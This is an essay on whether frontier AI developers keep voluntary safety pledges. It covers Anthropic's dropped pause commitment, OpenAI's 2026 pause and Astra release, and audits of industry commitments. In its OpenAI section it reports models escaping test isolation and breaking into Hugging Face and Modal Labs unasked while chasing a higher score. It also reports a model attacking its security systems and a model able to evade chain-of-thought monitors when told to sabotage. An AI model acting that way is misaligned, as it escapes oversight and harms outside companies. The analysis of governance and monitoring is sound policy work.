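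Karnofsky's main complaint is that the old policy set goals that nobody could reach in time. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next major thresholds within two years. Readers generally took the policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps make its models resistant to their jailbreaks as well. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this without pausing, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that it would amount to a pause. Staff had worked urgently on the ASL-3 safeguards, but they lost that urgency when they turned to ASL-4. They could attempt projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away.

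Karnofsky also felt the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He thought the public would gain little from the pause that would follow if a threshold were crossed. He does not think the pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions. His testimony deserves some weight because it is awkward for his employer, though it also supports the change he wanted.

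Karnofsky's argument against pausing alone depends on the gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show that it is high. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic had stopped development in May 2025 and asked governments to make everyone else stop too, officials would have asked for proof of danger, which it did not have. Karnofsky expects this gap to last a long time, which is partly why he thinks a lone pause would look alarmist.

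He also explains why Anthropic did not keep the old text until it had to use the escape clause. He thinks dropping the promise at the last moment would have taught other developers that they could discard such policies as soon as they became inconvenient. Changing it in advance and on principle seemed less harmful. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in future, but does not trust anyone to specify the right conditions beforehand.

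### What the old policy changed inside the company

Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks on weapons-related subjects than they would otherwise have been, and he does not regard it as a failure. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that screen prompts and answers for dangerous material, largely because the policy required that resistance.

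Much of the work was organisational. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure partners selling Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. A public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in May 2025, employees considering a change would point out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

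The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led to a large effort to limit how quickly data could leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He is also unsure whether the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort.

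This is fairly good evidence that a unilateral pledge can change a company's conduct. The filters cost money and annoyed customers, and Karnofsky describes in detail how the policy led people to accept both. But he was advising on the policy at the time, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without it. Some other companies introduced similar filters for biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as a sign of its influence, but it could also mean that the filters were worth having anyway.

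Karnofsky attributes most of the policy's effect to everyone at the company knowing that the leadership had publicly declared a goal, so missing it would be embarrassing and might affect performance reviews. He thinks the threat of a pause mattered less. He therefore expects the new roadmap to work about as well, or better, because its goals are realistic. He compares this to running a 5K faster when aiming for a personal record than for a world record. Mowshowitz doubts the roadmap will work as well, because a company that can change its own goals has less to fear from missing them.

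### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Several critics who follow Anthropic closely say that it led people to believe it had bound itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. According to Habryka, some also said that the company was aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not achieve it. He exempts Karnofsky, who he says always described the commitment to him as weaker.

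In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence in bold and accused the critic of not having read the document. Hubinger has since said that he was explaining the policy's conditions, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them. Mowshowitz and Habryka find this unconvincing, since a company that can change the conditions once it meets them has not made clear when it will pause. Hubinger does now think people should have less confidence in such policies, because he had always expected them to work by leading to regulation.

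Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that Anthropic had benefited from the impression of a stronger commitment. He said its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If he is right, Anthropic got some of the benefits of a binding promise without being bound.

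Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He wrote that the company's language and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those responsible. He added that the early versions of the policy never defined "commitment" and contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". He also accepted that the policy played some part in recruitment, but he did not agree that it had weakened the case for regulation, since its purpose was to show that such rules could work.

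Thomas also revealed that many employees had been able to see early discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025. This makes the public wording harder to defend, because in May 2025, after Karnofsky had started pushing for the change, Anthropic published a version that still opened with the old pledge. The change was only a proposal then, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before its release. But Anthropic could still have told outsiders that it was reconsidering its central promise.

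Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept the pause commitment. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it but wrong to have published it. Mowshowitz prefers an open retreat to a quiet change just before a release, but he thinks Anthropic should still lose trust, because public anger was what enforced the promise. Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. If everyone did so, companies could correct mistakes more easily, but a promise would give outsiders little assurance beyond the company's current opinion of what is best.

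Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought that keeping the promise and using the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer an honest policy with more transparency. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they think it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying its most capable models.

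Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense. It had reserved the right to revise the policy and followed its own procedure when it did, but readers had good reason to expect that revisions would change the tests and safeguards and keep the pause.

### Why the pledge failed

The escape clause does not explain the withdrawal. It applied only if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic never invoked it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross those thresholds first. If the company had kept its conditional promise of 2024, it would still have to pause in some cases where it no longer does.

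The commitment's bad design explains more of its withdrawal. The thresholds were hard to measure, Anthropic had an incentive to deny that its models had crossed them, and it had left the strictest safeguards largely undefined. It could have fixed some of these problems without giving up the pause, for example by letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. That would have reduced the pressure on its own staff to reach a convenient answer.

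But when Karnofsky complains that the goals were unachievable, he means that Anthropic could not achieve them without pausing, possibly for years. Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly that situation, so his complaint is not really about design. Both accounts give much the same reason why Anthropic was no longer willing to stop. Anthropic feared that developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Karnofsky thought that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, but he considered that implausible.

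The new policy supports this explanation, because Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models when it has a clear lead and could pause without losing first place. Competition was therefore probably the main reason the pledge failed, with poor design and an unhelpful government making a pause look even less worthwhile.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably ahead of its rivals when it changed the policy, and no model had yet triggered a pause. But unlike in 2023, the burdensome part of the promise might soon apply. Pledges may often fail this way, when a company expects a requirement to become burdensome and rewrites it before it takes effect. Looking only for violations would miss this kind of failure, because Anthropic had never failed to pause when its policy required it.

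The case does not show that every unilateral pledge will fail. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, which might have stopped it from training new models for years. But it kept its ASL-3 protections, which it says it could introduce "at reasonable costs", and still promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do.

The case also does not show that Anthropic will never hold back. The company can still pause, and Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it makes a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

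## OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy before the burdensome requirements applied. OpenAI's policy was still in force when one of its models reached the policy's highest level, and the company stopped some training and delayed the model's release. This is the main evidence that a developer's own rules can hold it back. But OpenAI's AI agents had also just broken into another company, so OpenAI had reason to stop even without a policy.

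### What the Preparedness Framework required

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and was still applying it in September 2026. The framework covers three dangerous abilities, with two thresholds for each: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. At the High threshold, a model could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold, the model could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

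A model is Critical at hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Such a model could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure before any customer used it, which is one reason the rules cover development.

If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had not written that standard. Its examples of safeguards covered only the High level, and it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

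An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone they name, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version "isn't much of a commitment", because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards would work.

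OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. But if the rival had almost no safeguards, being more protective would require little of OpenAI.

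### From the break-in to the release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned down some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got round the controls that should have isolated them, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Axios reported that the models also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and were trying to score higher on the test. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July.

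The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before resuming it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but did not give its exact dates.

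OpenAI had also been testing Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking capabilities. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, much of that work was still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company was using smaller runs to check how its models behaved.

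OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it delayed those versions more than Astra itself.

### What the delay cost

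OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave few figures. The clearest was for monitoring, which it estimated takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If a training run needs 1,000 chips to generate a model's practice attempts, monitoring them would take roughly another 200. Monitoring uses much less than 20% of OpenAI's total computing power. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

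An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass these costs directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. Other research and work on customer products continued.

It is hard to say how many weeks of sales OpenAI lost, because it had not announced a release date for Astra. The delay does not seem to have hurt its ranking much, since GPT-6 Astra still shared first place on Epoch AI's index seven weeks after its release. Demand also remained strong. By 11 September, OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.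 A company short of computing power loses less by launching late, since it could not have served all the extra customers anyway.

OpenAI could not have known in August that the delay would set it back so little. On 14 August its closest rival, Anthropic, said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so either would have had reason to fear looking slow. Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime. OpenAI did not invoke its rival clause in any of its announcements about Astra.

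### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI probably gave up some advantage by delaying Astra's release and pausing its largest training run. The framework bound OpenAI only if the company would not have stopped anyway.

Much of the press coverage attributed the pause to the written threshold. Fortune reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model became Critical, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety concerns. Some of the restrictions do follow from the threshold. After the 7 August finding, OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security requirements to Astra because the model might be Critical.

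OpenAI also announced that it suspected a threshold had been crossed the day after it formed that suspicion, and more than three weeks before confirming it. It had the usual incentive to deny the crossing, and it could have kept testing for another month before saying anything. The early announcement is probably the best evidence that OpenAI took the framework seriously.

But the threshold probably did not cause the two-week pause. By 30 July, Axios had reported that, according to Altman, the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. Altman may have meant the shorter stop on work that could execute code, but OpenAI itself said in September that it paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its infrastructure. A few days before the announcement about Astra, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, also told a security conference that the company was "consciously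 slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* includes this remark, but presents the Astra slowdown as required by the framework.

The break-in may have led to a pause by frightening people. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and a source told Axios that it had started a wider change in how the labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Alternatively, the pause may have been ordinary maintenance. If a company's software breaks through the controls around its research systems, engineers have to shut some of those systems down to repair them, regardless of what anyone has promised about AI.

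OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to believe of the first repairs, but more plausible of what came later. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until 28 August and used part of that time to gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. Ordinary security needs do not fully explain the delay, because a bank repairing its network would have no equivalent step.

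OpenAI may also have feared government action. By 10 August, lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, as Rep. Lieu's office noted in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release, and a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The fear would have been reasonable, since California sued OpenAI in November over agents that had escaped from tests. But there is little direct evidence of how much this fear mattered in August. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document on how its practices matched California and EU law, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

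OpenAI's conduct suggests that an incident alone can lead a developer to pause. Its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. No model had just crossed a new threshold. The company also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described the pause as a competitive disadvantage.

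Most likely, the break-in caused the two-week pause, and the threshold caused the extra restrictions on Astra and some of the delay to its release. Both probably contributed to the hold on the largest run. If so, the framework did bind OpenAI, but it caused only part of what people call the August pause. The evidence that the framework bound OpenAI would be much stronger if Astra had become Critical in a month without a break-in.

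### A halt that OpenAI could define

On 7 August, OpenAI announced stricter controls, paused the work on Astra that fell short of them and let the rest continue. If those controls were the Critical standard that the framework called for, the required halt to all development ended almost immediately. If they were not, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had written that standard. OpenAI's announcements do not make clear which reading it used.

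The framework's other requirement, that safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk, probably had more effect, but OpenAI itself decided when it had met that requirement. It had some good evidence for its decision. It tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard or impossible hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original hacking evaluation, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

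But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When researchers told it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes avoid detection. OpenAI considered this weakness tolerable, partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That judgment may be right, but the framework sets no maximum level of remaining risk, so an outsider cannot use it to check the decision.

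OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during the pause. On 18 August the company said it needed a broader approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023. One good reason for a revision was that OpenAI had not monitored every training run that used tools before the break-in. But the update was late, because OpenAI had planned to make it before any model became Critical.

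There was also some doubt about who was responsible for the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI set about rewriting its policy around the time the strictest parts were becoming relevant. But OpenAI first imposed restrictions under the old text, while Anthropic removed its promise before it had to pause. The changes OpenAI announced in August also added safeguards. By late September, it wanted to require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

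The most important question is whether the new framework keeps a clear instruction to halt. OpenAI now knows roughly how much time and computing power it loses to a Critical model, which it did not know in 2023 or 2025. It could use that knowledge to write a more realistic rule or a more lenient one.

Helen Toner, the former board member, nevertheless called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. By that measure, even a two-month halt could be too short, or a few hours could be enough. But the outcome depends heavily on who decides what is reasonable, and at OpenAI the chief executive made that decision.

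### Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos

Anthropic had withheld a model from general release four months earlier without a comparable rule. On 7 April 2026 it revealed that the model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June it released a safer version, and Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it.

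The decision was probably a matter of judgment rather than the result of a pledge. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause, and none of the thresholds in its new policy concerned hacking. The line it added in April about strongly considering a pause is too loose to have required the decision.

The Mythos case makes the OpenAI case weaker evidence that pledges bind developers. It shows that a frontier developer in close competition may withhold a valuable model for about two months because its managers think it is dangerous. OpenAI's managers might have delayed Astra for 27 days for the same reason, even without a Preparedness Framework.

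The events of August suggest the opposite. OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking and slowed down. Anthropic had no such threshold and saw no need to slow down, although its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. But OpenAI had more to repair, because its models had broken out of their test environment, whereas someone had given Anthropic's models internet access by accident.

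A written threshold also lets outsiders check whether a developer is keeping its commitment. On 7 August anyone could look up what OpenAI had said it would do with a Critical model and ask why some work on Astra was continuing. If Anthropic had released the original Mythos in May, people could have called the release reckless, but they would have struggled to show that the company had broken a commitment.

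## Reputation, and the record of pledges that rest on it

A written threshold restrains a company only if ignoring it would hurt the company, and where no law applies, most of that harm has to come through its reputation.

For a company to be punished for breaking its word, it must first have promised something specific enough to break. Outsiders must be able to see that it broke the promise, and a journalist, researcher or campaigner must publicise it. Then people the company needs, such as customers, recruits or legislators, must treat it worse. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of happening, given the steps before it, the company gets punished about 24% of the time. Alder, the imaginary developer, would save $2 billion by breaking its pledge and lose $2.5 billion if its staff and customers punished it. At 24%, the expected loss is $600 million, which is less than the saving,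 so Alder breaks the pledge.

Companies can also lower those odds themselves by wording a promise vaguely, keeping the relevant records private or rewriting the promise before they would have to break it.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work over the next four years. Few promises in the industry have included both a number and a deadline.

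Even so, it was hard to say what would break the pledge. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then have had to give the work 20 units by July 2027, but it could supply five a year or leave nearly all of them to the end. If its total had grown to 1,000 units by then, those 20 would be 2% of the total. Headline writers shortened the promise to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which would have been a far larger commitment.

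Nobody outside OpenAI could see how it divided up its chips. The dispute became public only in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%.

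OpenAI's deadline is still seven months away, and the company could argue that alignment work by other teams counts. But if Fortune's sources were right, it was not seriously trying to keep the promise while the team existed. Critics still bring this up. Investors seem to have minded less, since they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI that October. The company may have lost some recruits, but there is no good estimate of how many.

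### The White House commitments of 2023

One disputed promise can't show how often companies keep their word. The best attempt to count is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from seven companies in July 2023, eight more companies that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to supporting research on climate change and cancer.

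The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, two researchers independently looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The type of commitment mattered about as much as the company:

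| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
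| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |

Some of the high scores mean little. Half the companies made no audio or image models but still got full credit for marking their output. The eight that made such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but a company selling a model would do that without a promise to the White House. All 16 also got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to the same government consortium.

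Protecting model weights is expensive, and outsiders rarely see how well a company does it. This commitment had the lowest average score, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 23% in another. Palantir's score would account for exactly that difference. The low average may partly reflect secrecy, since a company that described its defences in detail would help thieves. But for each part of the commitment, at least one company showed that it was complying, so most of the others could probably have said more.

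Eight companies scored zero on rewards for outsiders who find flaws, even though such rewards are cheap for a large company and easy to publicise. Expense therefore doesn't explain all of the low scores.

These scores measure what companies have published. A company that spends heavily on security gets no points if it publishes nothing about it, and a good description of mediocre security may get full marks. The scoring also counts an education programme as much as a defence against the theft of model weights. A point doesn't mean that a company behaved well overall. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

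A high score also doesn't show that the commitment changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the White House wanted. If so, the commitments partly described what companies already did, and a company could score 83% without accepting any disadvantage. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they did for each commitment, partly so that others can tell whether the promise made a difference.

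### The Seoul commitments and xAI's missed date

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below them. The companies were to release details of the thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

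Many signatories missed that deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked them, found that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise. Four more companies had signed by the end of 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published none, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI.

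Twelve of the signatories, or 60%, eventually published a framework, which is the part of the pledge that anyone can verify. That is respectable for a promise without penalties, though several of the twelve, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, had frameworks before Seoul.

The quality of the documents was much lower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. This is a harsh standard, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it very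 hard to catch a company breaking its word.

Elon Musk's company xAI made a precise promise and missed its deadline. On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that would apply only to future models "not currently in development". It planned to release an updated version within three months. In July, with the update overdue, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. The finished framework is dated 20 August, more than three months late.

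Most of the conditions for reputational pressure were met in this case. xAI had set a deadline and publicly missed it, and watchdogs and journalists said so. But there is little sign that anyone xAI needed cared much. The month xAI released Grok 4, the US Defense Department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. The criticism may have helped to get the framework finished at all, which would be a small success for reputation.

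The episode also gives companies a reason to be vague. Critics could show that xAI had broken its promise because the promise included a date. If xAI had promised an update "in due course", it could have taken just as long without breaking its word.

### How three frameworks treat rivals and revisions

A company that has written exceptions into its framework can lower its safeguards without breaking a promise. OpenAI's exception for a rival's conduct at least requires a public acknowledgement. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each allow themselves flexibility in a different way.

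Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes rivals' conduct part of ordinary risk assessment. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model that could help with weapons or hacking is safe to release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If another company's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. It can also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends, for example if other developers apply the same level of security to similar models.

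Suppose a rival releases a model that can help amateurs make a pathogen, and its filters stop half of the attempts to get that help. Google DeepMind has a comparable model whose filters stop 70%, and would normally wait to release it until they stopped 95%. Under this framework, its reviewers could count the rival's weak filters as a reason to release now. They would not have to invoke an exception, announce that they had lowered a standard or show that they had asked the rival to improve. Outsiders might never learn that the rival had affected the decision.

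The reasoning is sound for one release. If a would-be attacker can already use a worse-protected model, a slightly better-protected one probably doesn't help them much. But the rival can make the same argument about its next model, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Google DeepMind doesn't list rivals' models as a factor in one kind of decision, whether its safeguards against a model that pursues its own aims are good enough. That makes sense, because a badly behaved model at another company doesn't make Google DeepMind's safer.

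Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a stricter baseline. Meta mostly assesses whether a model makes a catastrophe easier than it would be without advanced AI, so a rival's dangerous model does not make Meta's own count as safer. However, the framework allows Meta to re-evaluate safeguards as "industry practices evolve".

In a larger change, Meta's April 2026 framework replaced "Stop development", the 2025 measure for a model at the critical level, with "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may now continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and must protect the model's weights as far as is "commercially practicable". The practical difference could be small, since Meta must still validate safeguards before it continues. But outsiders can't easily check whether a risk is acceptable, whereas they could have checked whether Meta had stopped.

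Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and parts of it are. For example, in one test of biological knowledge, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. But while Meta became more specific about testing, where being specific requires it to give up fairly little, it became less specific about halting.

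xAI's current framework (2026) allows development and release only if xAI determines that the risks are "acceptable". This test is so loose that a company using it has little need for an exception based on what its rivals do.

All three companies expect to keep revising their frameworks. Google DeepMind and Meta review theirs at least once a year, and xAI does so "periodically". Google DeepMind expects its framework to "evolve substantially". Its latest revision is the only one the company published without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk. An unannounced revision can attract attention only if someone reads the documents closely enough to notice it.

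### An index meant to create pressure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades AI companies twice a year with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure" on them. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence available by 3 June, mostly public documents, along with answers from the five companies that returned a questionnaire. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

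Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The finding covers rather different changes. Anthropic removed an explicit promise, while the reviewers criticized OpenAI for a framework that lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. They finished grading before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August.

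The grades are a small test of reputation. Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise in February, and its overall grade stayed at C+, the same as the previous winter. Its safety framework still had the highest grade, a B-, which is defensible because it remained more detailed than its competitors' frameworks. But a customer or recruit who used the index to choose the most careful company would have chosen Anthropic both before and after the withdrawal. When all the leading companies loosen similar promises, none of them can fall far in a ranking.

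Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the index's judges are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses using them. These are fair reasons to treat the exact grades with caution, but weaker reasons to doubt that the pause commitments changed, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

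Hidden conduct is a problem for the institute, as it was for the White House study. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and it did not try to grade their spending on the security of model weights because they rarely disclose how much they spend.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and took the number of replies as a sign "that they care". He may be right, but he has an interest in thinking so, and answering a questionnaire takes little effort. xAI, which had taken part before, did not reply this time. An older index that graded technology companies on users' rights provides somewhat better evidence. A study by Kogen, cited by Wang and colleagues, drew on internal documents and interviews with companies and civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners information they could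 use. A grade may therefore influence a company more by helping people who already want to press it than by changing its customers' minds.

### What happened in the chemical industry

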